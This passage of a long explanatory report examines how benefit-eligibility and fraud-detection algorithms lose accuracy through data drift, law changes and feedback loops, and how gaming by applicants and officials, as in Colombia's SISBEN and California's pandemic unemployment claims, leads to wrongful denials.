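These changes often come together, because P(y) is the sum of P(y|x) × P(x) over every possible set of facts. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an American online shop that built a model to predict which customers would stop buying. The shop then ran a "buy one, get two free" promotion, which brought in a different mix of customers, a change called covariate shift. There was also concept shift, a change in how the facts relate to the outcome. Customers who received large discounts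 by email had been more likely to stop buying before the promotion, but were less likely to afterwards. The model's accuracy score fell by about 7%. Because both shifts happened at once, the drop can't be attributed to either one alone.

### Changes that governments and suppliers make

A change in the law can make a government tool inaccurate immediately. Australian job seekers have to complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payments of anyone who repeatedly failed to do so without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then let officials choose whether to impose these penalties, so they had to consider the person's circumstances first, but the computer system kept cancelling payments automatically.

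According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 964 people lost their payments this way before the employment department paused the cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 people lost theirs after the pause, under a section of the law that the department did not deal with until September. The Ombudsman found that the cancellations were unlawful and that quality checks at both responsible agencies had missed them. The department had also consulted too little with its own operational staff and Services Australia, which makes the payments, while the law was being drafted. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that a Deloitte review also found that the system's logic did not match the law.

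This is a clearer case of drift than any of the five well-known scandals, because the software applied the old law correctly until the law changed. It is less clear how many of the cancellations were wrongful denials, because an official who considered each person's circumstances might still have cancelled some of the payments.

A tool can also become less accurate when a form or data feed changes. Suppose a benefits form used to ask for monthly rent and a redesigned version asks for weekly rent. A model fitted to the old answers would treat £200 a week as £200 a month and might flag the tenant for an implausibly low rent. Similarly, if a payroll data feed broke and the software filled the gaps with zeros, the affected workers would appear to have no earnings. In both examples, the model stays the same but receives incorrect data, as Allegheny County's child protection tool did.

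Suppliers can also change the software. If an agency uses a language model to summarise medical files, a new version may write clearer summaries but leave out different documents. When VA changed its summary software in 2022, the summaries showed no sign of improvement.

Changes like these are easier to prepare for than changes in people's lives, because someone at the agency or the supplier knows the date in advance. The agency can run the old and new versions on the same claims before switching.

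### What a small rise in false flags does

Suppose drift raises the invented tool's false positive rate from 5% to 8% and leaves its sensitivity at 60%. The agency still handles 100,000 claims, 2% of them improper.

| | At launch | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 4,900 | 7,840 |
| Correct flags | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Wrongful denials if reviewers uphold 10% of false flags | 490 | 784 |
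| Wrongful denials if reviewers uphold 40% of false flags | 1,960 | 3,136 |

Wrongful denials rise by 60% even though the reviewers are no worse at their job. The total number of flags also rises, from 6,100 to 9,040, so without extra staff, reviewers have about a third less time for each file. If rushing raised the wrongful uphold rate from 10% to 15%, wrongful denials would reach 1,176, more than double the original number.

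### How quickly poverty formulas go out of date

Governments use proxy means tests in at least fifty low- and middle-income countries, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Such a test needs two kinds of data. A detailed survey measures how much a sample of households consume. A statistician uses the survey to calculate how much weight a formula should give each household trait, such as the number of rooms or children. A much larger register lists those traits for every household that might qualify, and the formula turns them into scores.

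The register and the formula can both go out of date. The data are stale if a family has sold its motorbike but the register still lists it. The formula is stale if motorbikes have become so cheap that poor families own them too, even if the register is correct. In the notation above, with y now meaning whether the household is poor, stale data give the wrong x for a household, while the formula becomes stale when P(y|x) changes.

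*Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) measured how errors increase when the data and formula aren't updated, using ten years of nationwide surveys from four African countries. When both were up to date, the average error rate was 42.4%, counting both exclusion errors, where a poor household misses out, and inclusion errors, where a household that isn't poor gets a place. The rate rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Aiken and colleagues also analysed six low- and middle-income countries and found a similar rise of roughly 1.5 to 1.9 points a year.

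If a programme has 1,000 places for 1,000 poor households, each poor household it misses leaves a place for one that isn't poor. The two kinds of error are therefore equal in number. At the average rates, a new formula misses 424 of the poor households. Programmes typically go five to eight years between updates, and the formula misses about 509 after five years and about 560 after eight.

After five years, drift accounts for about 85 of the 509 households wrongly denied, or one in six. The tool would have missed the rest at launch, because a home's rooms and roof are a rough guide to what a family can afford.

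Stale data did about three times as much harm as a stale formula, so an agency that refits its formula but keeps the old register fixes the smaller part of the problem. Updating the register usually costs more, because someone has to visit every household again.

Aiken and colleagues weighed survey costs against the cost of misdirected benefits and concluded that most programmes should update both the register and the formula every one to three years. A simplified version of this calculation shows why the answer depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose an update costs $15 per registered household, and the programme pays out an average of $200 a year per registered household. Each year of ageing misdirects another 1.7% of that money, or $3.40. If the agency updates every T years, its average annual cost per household is:

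15 ÷ T + 3.40 × (T − 1) ÷ 2

| Years between updates | Survey cost per year | Extra misdirected money per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15.00 | $0.00 | $15.00 |
| 3 | $5.00 | $3.40 | $8.40 |
| 5 | $3.00 | $6.80 | $9.80 |
| 8 | $1.88 | $11.90 | $13.78 |

Updating every three years is cheapest here. Updating every year would be cheapest if the programme paid $1,000 per registered household, and about every nine years if it paid $20. The calculation values a wrongful denial at no more than the money that went to someone else. An agency that also counted the harm to a family left without food would update more often.

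### Does the formula age, or do people's lives change?

A household can become poor soon after an accurate assessment. *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020) studied this in Nouna, an area of north-western Burkina Faso. In 2007, each village and town neighbourhood chose its poorest 30% of households to receive half-price health insurance. A public meeting in each community elected three people who knew it well. The three ranked the households separately and then agreed on a list.

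The researchers also surveyed households' consumption that year and calculated which households a proxy means test based on 15 traits would have chosen. They repeated the survey in 2008 and 2009 and compared both lists with the households then in the poorest 30%.

| Share of all households wrongly classified | 2007 | 12 months later | 30 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 32.3% | 36.5% | 38.2% |
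| Community ranking | 37.0% | 32.4% | 38.8% |
| Choosing at random | 42.5% | 42.6% | 42.2% |

These percentages look better than the 42.4% in the African study only because they count every household, including the many that were obviously not poor. The Burkina Faso formula missed about half of the poor households even in 2007.

After 30 months, the formula was only four percentage points better than choosing at random. The researchers had fitted it to the 2007 survey and then tested it on the same survey, which made its starting accuracy look too high, so some of the apparent decline in the first year isn't drift. The later rise in error, from 36.5% to 38.2%, doesn't have this problem, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

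Households moved in and out of poverty quickly. Of those in the poorest 30% in 2007, 53% were no longer in that group a year later, although errors in measuring consumption may account for some of this movement. The community rankings became more accurate over the same year. The gap between the two methods' error rates in any single year could be due to chance, but the nine-point swing between 2007 and 2008 was too large for that. Neighbours seem to have given more weight to traits that predicted future consumption and considered possessions that the formula left out, such as carts and televisions. By 2009 this advantage had gone, except perhaps in the town.

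Hillebrecht and colleagues conclude that a proxy means test in a place like Nouna would need repeating almost every year. Many programmes make their first payment a year or more after the assessment, so the list may be badly out of date before anyone receives money.

The season in which a survey takes place can also matter. Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, used a survey from Malawi in which 61% of households interviewed in the harvest season were poor, compared with 69% in the lean season before it. Formulas built from each season's interviews gave the same traits different weights, which put smaller households at a disadvantage. Season may also have affected the Burkina Faso results, because the last survey took place at the end of the year and the first two in spring.

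A tool can become less accurate even when it is given up-to-date data. Some governments and aid agencies have tried using mobile phone records, which update automatically, instead of household visits. Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, tested this in Haiti with 505 people whose wealth they knew from surveys in 2018 and 2021. A model fitted to the 2018 survey and phone records explained 19% of the variation in people's wealth that year. With new phone records, the same model explained only 13% of the variation in 2021.

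A new model fitted to the 2021 data did even worse than the old one, explaining only 10%. The paper's summary gives the opposite impression, that the old model was 15% to 30% worse than a new one. The old model may have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had fitted it to the same 505 people. Still, the results don't suggest that retraining would have helped. Phone records may have become less informative. People were moving their calls and messages to apps such as WhatsApp, which hide whom they contact and how often, and the pandemic had changed how they used their phones.

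### When a shock hits everyone

Drift is most dangerous when many people become poor at once while their recorded traits stay the same. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* describes a competition that tested this. Participants built models using three surveys that recorded household consumption. They then used the models to estimate poverty in three newer surveys, from which the organisers had removed the consumption figures. Participants could check their models against data from 2015 to 2018, but the final test used data from 2022, after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

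The models' estimates often showed a fall in poverty when poverty had risen. The models relied on traits such as education, housing and employment, which may not change when wages collapse. If a model records only whether a worker has a job, its estimate stays the same when his pay is halved.

The earlier data were also a poor guide to which model to use. Nearly half of the participants submitted a model that was not their best. Only one of those who had built a model good enough for the top ten finished there. An agency that picks a tool by its score on past claims faces the same problem, because a small lead on old data may disappear or reverse on new data.

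More sophisticated software doesn't prevent this loss of accuracy. The World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis* compared a simple linear formula with three machine-learning methods, using pairs of surveys from several countries.

| | Actual poverty, before and after | Estimates from slow-changing traits | Linear formula with fast-changing answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, COVID-19 | 18.5% to 21.9% | A fall | 21.2% |
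| Afghanistan, severe crisis | 38.3% to 54.5% | 34% to 43% | 53.3% |

Some answers changed quickly, such as whether the family had eaten meat or sugar in the past week. In Rwanda, where living standards were rising, the models performed well without these answers.

These models estimate how many people in a country are poor, not which families should receive money, but a benefit formula based on slow-changing traits has a similar weakness. *Shooting a Moving Target* explains that proxy means tests predict the stable part of a household's income, so their scores may miss a sudden loss even if the data are up to date. A family that lost its wages last month still has the same roof, so another visit will not change its score unless the visitor asks about something that has changed.

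### Evidence from richer countries

The published figures for the rich-country tools described so far, such as DWP's advances model and VA's summary software, don't separate drift from other possible causes.

The most suggestive case is another DWP model, which selects claims to review for Housing Benefit, a British payment towards rent. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that two thirds of the high-risk claims reviewed in a pilot were being paid the wrong amount, compared with only one third over three years of full use. The Guardian reports that more than 200,000 people with legitimate claims faced an investigation, but the figures do not include how many of them lost money.

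For every two correct flags, the tool made one false flag in the pilot and four in full use. Drift alone would have to be severe to explain this. If sensitivity and the base rate had stayed the same, the false positive rate would have had to quadruple, for instance from 5% to 20%. The pilot may instead have concentrated on the riskiest claims or used more experienced reviewers. The mix of claimants was also changing, as working-age tenants moved to Universal Credit. Figures for each year would help separate these explanations, because drift usually causes a gradual decline, whereas an unrepresentative pilot would cause a drop as soon as full use began.

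### How a tool's decisions change its training data

A fraud model needs past cases with known outcomes. Often the recorded outcome is just what the agency decided, and the old tool influenced that decision.

Suppose half of the 100,000 claimants in the worked example have family abroad. They are as honest as the other half, but the tool flags 8% of their proper claims and 2% of the other half's, which averages 5%. Reviewers uphold 90% of correct flags and 40% of false ones.

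| | Family abroad | No family abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Really improper | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Justified denials | 540 | 540 |
| Wrongful denials | 1,568 | 392 |
| Share recorded as improper | 4.2% | 1.9% |

In the agency's records, people with family abroad are now more than twice as likely to make an improper claim. A new model fitted to those records will give these people higher scores and flag more of them. Reviewers will uphold some of the extra false flags, so the next set of records will show an even higher rate of improper claims for the group. The agency may never discover this, because it rarely investigates claims that the tool did not flag.

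Automation bias strengthens the loop. If reviewers upheld only 10% of false flags, the recorded rates would be 1.9% and 1.3%, a much smaller gap. Better review therefore protects future claimants as well as people under review now.

An agency can also wrongly record fraud when a claimant doesn't reply. For example, the Child Benefit claims that HMRC recorded as fraudulent or incorrect included those of people who never answered its letters. If HMRC trained a model on those results, the model would treat traits common among people who don't answer letters, such as a recent change of address, as signs of having moved abroad.

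Payments can distort the data in the other direction. If a cash transfer lifts a family out of poverty, a later survey will record a family that has the traits of a poor household but is not poor. A formula fitted to that survey may give those traits less weight, and similar families could lose the payment that had kept them out of poverty. Hillebrecht and colleagues, who needed to avoid this effect in Burkina Faso, judged that a discount on health insurance, which few households took up, was too small to change who was poor.

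### When does retraining help?

Retraining works well when the link between facts and outcomes has changed and the agency has a trustworthy new measure of the outcome. A new survey of household consumption is one such measure because it doesn't depend on who received benefits under the old formula, though the benefits may have changed what some families consume. For a fraud model, the nearest equivalent is a full investigation of randomly chosen claims. Past denials are much less reliable. Removing denials that were overturned on appeal helps a little, but many people who were wrongly denied never appeal.

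Another difficulty is that outcomes take a long time to arrive. The online shop had to wait a year to learn whether a customer had left, so the model it built in September 2013 used only people who had first bought something by September 2012. The promotion began the following month. A benefits agency that waits for appeals to finish will likewise train on claims that are a year or more old. If it doesn't wait, its training data will include more mistakes.

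When the law changes, someone has to change the procedure itself, because retraining a model on old decisions won't correct it. If Australia's system had used a model fitted to past cancellations, every case from before April 2022 would have followed the old rule, which gave officials no choice, and a retrained model would have reproduced that rule. Retraining could help only after officials had made enough decisions under the new law.

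Agencies must also decide how much of the old data to keep. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) criticises the usual way of updating poverty formulas as "memoryless", because the agency throws away what it learned from earlier surveys. The paper proposes Bayesian updating, which combines the old and new evidence. Suppose an old survey of 8,000 households gave a trait a weight of 0.30, and a new survey of 2,000 gives it 0.20. If each household counts equally, the combined weight is 0.28:

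(8,000 × 0.30 + 2,000 × 0.20) ÷ 10,000 = 0.28

This is sensible if the true weight has stayed the same and the difference comes from the small size of the new survey. If a crisis has changed the true weight to 0.20, the old households make the estimate too high. The agency could count each old household as a quarter of a new one, which would give an estimate of 0.25, but it would still have to judge how much conditions had changed.

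Retraining does not help if the tool lacks the facts that matter. In a sudden crisis, a better remedy is to add questions whose answers change quickly, as the World Bank researchers did. Those questions worked in surveys where the answers did not decide who got paid, but a family applying for benefits has a reason to say it ate no meat if it knows that eating meat counts against it.

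## How can gaming by some people cause others to be refused?

Agencies usually worry about gaming because it leads them to pay people who don't qualify, but it can also lead them to refuse people who do. An agency may respond with a stricter rule that honest applicants fail, or gamers may use up a fixed budget. Fraudsters may imitate honest claims until those look suspicious too, and gaming can make good evidence less convincing. Most research on these effects is mathematical modeling, but California's unemployment agency provides a large real-world case.

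### A game with a published rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model of gaming. It begins with the example of a school that knows children do better if their parents own many books. If the school selects pupils by counting books, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

In a benefits version of the model, the agency announces a rule f, which equals 1 for applicants it will pay and 0 for everyone else. A person with features x then picks new features x′ to make this as large as possible:

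f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x to x′, as a share of what the benefit is worth to that person. Someone who already passes changes nothing. Anyone else games the rule if a change costing less than 1 would win the benefit. (The original paper scores a rejection as −1 instead of 0, so people in it will spend up to 2.)

Suppose the law grants a $1,000 benefit to anyone whose real need is at least 60 points. One hundred people apply at each whole-number level of need from 40 to 79, so 2,000 of the 4,000 applicants qualify. The agency can't measure need directly, so it relies on a questionnaire. A coach teaches people to exaggerate their answers and charges $95 for each point this adds to their score. Paying $950 for ten points is worthwhile if it secures the benefit, but eleven points would cost $1,045.

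If the agency pays everyone who scores 60, all 1,000 people whose real need is between 50 and 59 can pay a coach to help them reach that score. An agency that expects this can raise the cut-off to 70, which people whose real need is in the 60s can afford to reach but those in the 50s can't. If everyone games the score whenever they would gain from it, the agency makes no mistakes. Hardt and colleagues use this idea in their main result, which shows that for a broad class of costs, an agency that knows the costs can get close to the best possible accuracy. In the example, though, that accuracy depends on eligible people paying a coach to help them exaggerate.

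### Honest applicants under a higher cut-off

Now suppose that only half of the applicants at each level are willing to game. The others don't know about the coach or won't lie.

| Cut-off | Ineligible people paid | Wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 500 | 0 |
| 65 | 250 | 250 |
| 70 | 0 | 500 |

Raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 prevents 500 overpayments but wrongly denies 500 people who answered honestly. The result is much worse if the agency overestimates gaming. If only one applicant in ten games the system, the higher cut-off prevents 100 overpayments and causes 900 wrongful denials.

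Gaming is easy to overestimate, because people can game a rule only if they understand it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) points out that a rule may be too complex to understand, or its owner may keep it private. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) suggest raising a cut-off gradually as people learn to game it.

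Eligible people who game the stricter rule get the benefit, but they have to pay to do so. Milli and colleagues define a rule's social burden as the average cost that qualified people would have to pay to pass it. If all 2,000 eligible people in the example could use the coach, the burden would be zero with a cut-off of 60, $71.25 with 65 and $261.25 with 70. The burden grows faster than the cut-off because with a higher cut-off more people have to pay, and each of them pays more.

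The paper proves that this trade-off is general, provided that looking worse takes no effort or money and looking better gets harder the more a person has to change. Any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the rule that would be best without it then also puts a higher burden on qualified people. The paper recommends a compromise for cases such as disaster relief, where victims would find it very hard to change the features they are judged on, but people who game the rule take scarce aid.

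### When the budget is fixed

A cut-off can also rise without any official deciding to be stricter. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) studies programmes that rank applicants by score and accept only a fixed share of them, so one person's result depends on what everyone else does.

Suppose the agency in the example has enough money for 2,000 people. Without gaming, it would pay everyone with a score of at least 60. If half the applicants game, the cut-off rises to 65. The agency then pays 1,250 gamers whose real need is at least 55 and 750 honest people whose need is at least 65. 250 eligible people lose their places to 250 ineligible ones, as in the middle row of the table.

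In the model, applicants respond to the previous year's cut-off, so the cut-off may rise and fall for several years before it settles. Sahoo and Wager note that gaming poses little risk to some programmes. A Kenyan scheme that subsidised mosquito nets considered household size and whether a family had a child under ten, which few people would change to get a net. Gaming also doesn't directly cause others to be refused benefits that the state must pay to everyone who qualifies. The problem is more relevant to cash-transfer schemes with a limited number of places, or to waiting lists for housing.

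### When fraudulent claims look honest

The hypothetical fraud tool from earlier sections flags 60% of improper claims and 5% of proper ones. Suppose fraudsters learn which details raise a claim's score and copy the details of ordinary claims. The tool now flags only 40% of improper claims. To get back to 60%, the agency lowers the score needed to flag a claim. Because proper and improper claims now look more alike, this also raises the share of proper claims flagged to 9%.

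| Per 100,000 claims | Before imitation | After imitation | After the agency responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| Correct flags | 1,200 | 800 | 1,200 |
| False flags | 4,900 | 4,900 | 8,820 |
| Wrongful denials if reviewers uphold 10% of false flags | 490 | 490 | 882 |

Imitation alone costs the agency money but doesn't change the number of wrongful denials. The agency harms honest claimants when it responds by lowering the threshold for flagging claims. If reviewers uphold 90% of correct flags, the lower threshold leads to 360 more justified denials and 392 more wrongful ones. If they uphold 40% of false flags, wrongful denials rise from 1,960 to 3,528. Reviewers also have 10,020 files to check instead of 6,100.

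*The 2022-23 Budget* (2022), by California's Legislative Analyst's Office, describes a similar case during the pandemic. Fraudsters targeted a temporary federal benefit for self-employed workers, whose earnings the state's Employment Development Department couldn't check against payroll records. Some used stolen identities, which can match official records perfectly, while an honest claim may fail a check because of a small discrepancy. The department sent about 40% of all unemployment applications for manual checks, often because of missing information or minor mismatches. A team appointed by the governor found that staff uncovered one fraud for every 500 claims they flagged for closer review.

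The California State Auditor reported more than $10 billion in claims that the department later considered possibly fraudulent. In its response to the auditor, the department described attacks by domestic and international crime rings and said it had hired Thomson Reuters to check its data for signs of fraud. In December 2020 it used the company's fraud scores to stop payments on 1.1 million claims without warning. At least 600,000 of these were legitimate, about 6% of the nearly 10 million claims examined, so even a modest error rate can affect many people.

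In California, fraud by some people clearly led an agency to cut off others. This doesn't show that imitation caused the software's mistakes, because a crude tool could have made them anyway. The suspensions also came after the worst of the fraud. The Legislative Analyst's Office notes that fraudulent claims for the federal benefit had already fallen dramatically once the department stopped backdating claims automatically, which removed the large first payment that had attracted fraudsters.

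Claimants can also suffer when the companies that provide their care are suspected of gaming the system. After a series of large frauds, Minnesota began withholding payments from more service providers on suspicion alone. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota investigators are halting payments earlier and longer when fraud is suspected* reports that these freezes can last for months, may force businesses to close, and have also affected providers with no known link to fraud. When a provider closes, its clients may lose their care even though the state still considers them eligible.

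The state hired a contractor, Optum, to look for suspicious claims. FOX 9's *DHS Audit* reports that Optum's analytics flagged 90% of claims over four years in the programme that covers autism services. Flagging that many gives reviewers little idea of where to look. CBS News' *Minnesota watchdog urges stronger safeguards against Medicaid fraud* says the state found that many of the claims Optum first flagged across its programmes were not a problem once the analytics reflected the rules better. KFGO reports that when Optum began checking claims before payment, at a rate of 100,000 every two weeks, the first round led to just over 70 denials, none for suspected fraud.

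### When good evidence becomes less convincing

Gaming can hurt an honest claimant even if the agency keeps the same standard of proof. Suppose half of all applicants for a disability benefit are eligible, and that 90% of eligible applicants and 10% of ineligible ones have a supporting letter from a doctor. An applicant with a letter then has a 90% chance of being eligible. If a few obliging clinics start selling letters, and half of the ineligible applicants get one, the chance drops to 64%:

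(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

An official who wants to be 75% sure would have accepted an honest claimant's letter before the clinics opened but rejected the same letter afterwards.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse how far a decision-maker should rely on evidence that people can manipulate. In their model, the evidence a person presents has two parts:

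x = η + mβγ

The first part, η, is what the person would have presented without any incentive to game. The second part, the gaming, increases with how easy the evidence is to manipulate (m), how strongly the decision depends on the evidence (β) and how good the person is at gaming (γ). The decision-maker sees only the total, so a needy person and a skilled gamer can look the same.

The paper finds that the decision-maker should rely on the evidence less than the data seem to justify. In its illustration, an agency that ignores gaming gives the evidence a weight (β) of 1. After seeing how people respond, it keeps adjusting the weight until it reaches 0.7, which the resulting data appear to justify. Lowering the weight to 0.6 gives better results still, because people game less and their evidence becomes more informative.

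This advice works better for payments that rise gradually with a score than for yes-or-no decisions. It could also harm claimants whose only evidence is a doctor's letter, so an agency that gives letters less weight would need to offer another way to prove a disability, such as its own examination.

### When some people can respond more easily

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study what happens when gaming costs one group more than another. Suppose that, in the coaching example, half of the applicants at each level speak the coach's language and pay $95 a point. The rest need an interpreter and pay $190 a point, so they can afford only five points. All applicants game when the benefit is worth more to them than the coaching costs, and the agency must use the same cut-off for both groups.

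With a cut-off of 65, the agency makes no mistakes about people who need an interpreter, but it pays 250 ineligible people who speak the coach's language. With a cut-off of 70, it makes no mistakes about people who speak the coach's language, but it refuses 250 eligible people who need an interpreter. Any cut-off in between produces some of each error. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best rule wrongly accepts people only from the group that can game more easily and wrongly refuses people only from the other group.

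Helping the disadvantaged group to game can leave some of its members worse off. Suppose the agency set the cut-off at 65 to avoid wrongful denials and now pays half of the coaching fee for people who need an interpreter. They can then also afford to raise their scores by ten points, so the agency can raise the cut-off to 70 without refusing anyone eligible. An applicant with an interpreter and a real need of 65 used to qualify for free and must now spend $475. One with a need of 60 still pays $950. No applicant in either group is better off, although the agency's decisions become more accurate. The paper proves that subsidies have this effect in some cases, but not in all.

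A stricter cut-off can also widen the gap between groups, even when their members find it equally hard to raise their scores, if qualified people in one group tend to have lower scores. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. The scores were real, but the researchers assumed how hard they were to raise, so the study illustrates the effect without measuring it.

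Zuo and Khalili (2026) prove in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* that fixed cut-offs are also unfair to individuals when people game them, and propose making some decisions partly at random. That would be hard to use for most benefits, because anyone who meets the legal conditions is entitled to the payment.

### Gaming, real change and honest help

People whose details change after a rule comes in are not always gaming it. A man who cuts his working hours to get below an income limit has actually lowered his income, so he now qualifies. Lawmakers may dislike this, but refusing him would be a wrongful denial. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) similarly warns that a decision rule may reject people who have genuinely improved.

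Some rules encourage real effort better than others. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) uses the example of a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. The same reasoning applies to a job seeker whose agency awards points for applications and interviews. Suppose an hour of real job hunting earns two points for applications and two for interviews. An hour of sending hopeless applications earns three points for applications, and an hour of inventing interviews earns three for interviews.

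If the agency counts only applications, an hour of gaming earns three points and an hour of real job hunting earns two. If it counts both measures equally, job hunting earns four points and gaming earns three. To match an hour of real effort on both measures, a gamer would need 2/3 of an hour on each, or 80 minutes in total. If each kind of gaming earned five points an hour, matching an hour of job hunting would take only 48 minutes, and no choice of weights would make job hunting the better option. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever some rule that rewards higher scores can encourage the desired effort, a weighted sum can too.

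Rules can also discourage people from seeking help they need. The paper cites the writer Virginia Eubanks, who argues that families could avoid food stamps or public housing if a child protection tool counts past use of them. These families would not appear among wrongful denials because they never apply.

Honest help with a form, like gaming, changes a claimant's answers without changing her circumstances. But honest help makes the answers more accurate, as when an adviser helps a disabled woman explain that she can climb stairs only on good days, whereas the coach in the example makes them less accurate. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) treats medical diagnoses as facts that can't change in response to a rule, but a claimant can change how she describes her condition.

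An agency may be unable to tell the two apart if it looks only for changed answers or for wording that many claims share. If it treats an adviser's clients as suspects because one of them lied, it repeats the mistake of the Dutch fraud teams who stopped payments to every parent who had used the same childminding agency.

### Choosing a cut-off when people can game it

Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, considers programmes that help some people and harm others. His example is a subsidised scheme for building a credit record, which accepts applicants whose predicted gain is above a cut-off. Applicants can improve their records by getting a friend or relative to add them to an established credit card account, even though this may not change their finances. Some will then be accepted into a scheme that doesn't help them.

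If everyone can inflate their predicted gain by the same amount, raising the cut-off by that amount restores the ideal selection, just as a cut-off of 70 did when everyone used the coach. If some people can inflate it more than others, the best single cut-off depends on the goal. Bong simulated three groups who could raise their predicted gain by up to 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35. An ideal selection would have produced an average gain of about 0.30 per applicant, and the table shows how much of that gain each rule lost.

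| Goal | Cut-off | Lost by accepting people the scheme harms | Lost by refusing people it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore gaming | 0 | 0.135 | 0.000 |
| Limit the largest loss in any group | 0.625 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| Maximise the total gain | 0.773 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Accept nobody the scheme harms | 0.901 | 0.000 | 0.014 |

The strictest rule refuses the most people who would have gained. It is hardest on the group least able to inflate its records, whose members qualify only if their real gain would be at least 0.55 (0.90 − 0.35). A separate cut-off for each group removed almost all of the loss, but the law may not allow it.

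The exact results assume that people respond rationally, that gaming never changes what they would gain, and that the burden of gaming rises with the square of the size of the change. Bong also ran simulations in which the agency had to estimate how far people could inflate their records. Allowing for gaming still removed most of the loss. No real programme has tested the method.

Unlike the credit scheme, cash benefits seldom harm people who receive them without qualifying, unless the agency later demands the money back. The case for a strict cut-off therefore depends mainly on how much public money it saves, which the agency has to weigh against the harm to eligible people who are refused.

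## Who games benefit systems in practice, and does secrecy prevent it?

Applicants do game benefit rules, but some of the largest documented cases involve officials and public agencies. Keeping a formula secret makes it harder for applicants to game, at least for a while. Secrecy does much less to stop insiders, who often know the formula or can find it out.

### Local officials in Colombia

In the 1990s Colombia introduced a proxy means test called SISBEN. Municipal staff interviewed families in poorer neighbourhoods about their housing, schooling and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

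In the early years, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and some municipalities held unusually many interviews before mayoral elections. Sometime after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials a presentation and a pamphlet explaining the formula. From 1998, there were noticeably more people just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap grew in later years. Household surveys that had no bearing on benefits showed no such gap, so a change in the economy is an unlikely explanation.

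When the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most of them matched, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the computer produce the score. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same municipality and month. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods were recorded as interviewed on a single day. They all had a score of 31, the same reported schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data entry clerk.

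Of the people with suspicious answers, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of those in a 1993 national survey. The total of 415,000 is only a rough guide to the amount of cheating, because the researchers had to choose how much similarity was suspicious, and poor neighbours may truthfully give similar answers. The total also leaves out anyone who changed answers more carefully.

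Politics seems to have been one motive. The jump at the cut-off was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election was close. Weaker evidence suggests the jump was smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations, which could have made cheating riskier. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could still help their party or run for another post later.

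*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an estimate that the manipulation was worth 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget. It is harder to say how many eligible people lost out, because that depends on whether the number of insurance places was fixed or the government paid for extra ones.

### Caseworkers who change the answers

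A caseworker can also change an answer to help one client. Suppose a formula counts a television as a sign of wealth. A caseworker who knows that a family's only television is broken might leave it off the form. This could prevent a wrongful denial, but nobody who later uses the records will know that the answer is false. A formula refitted to those records could misjudge what poor families own.

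The same power lets an official keep an eligible person out. Björkegren and colleagues cite research by Niehaus and others (2013), who found that when officials can be corrupted, adding more poverty indicators to a test can make its results worse. More indicators make eligibility harder to verify. A family without a car knows that it qualifies if the rule excludes only families with one. But if the rule combines 30 answers, a dishonest official can claim that the family scored too high and ask for a bribe to fix it.

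Favours are much easier to detect than exclusions in the Colombian data. Lowering many scores creates a visible cluster just under the cut-off, but a family that an official never interviews has no score.

### Households in Indonesia

Applicants can game a proxy means test by giving up an asset or hiding it. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) reports a national experiment with the Indonesian government that tested both. In 2015 the government sent interviewers to 25 million households to collect the data it would use to decide who got benefits. It first held public meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the answers would affect eligibility. The questions were public but the formula was secret.

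The researchers randomly varied two questions across the country's 34 provinces. The first asked households either whether they owned a flat-screen television or how many rooms they had. The second asked about either mobile phone SIM cards or the type of toilet. The government didn't use any of these questions to choose beneficiaries, but households had no way of knowing that.

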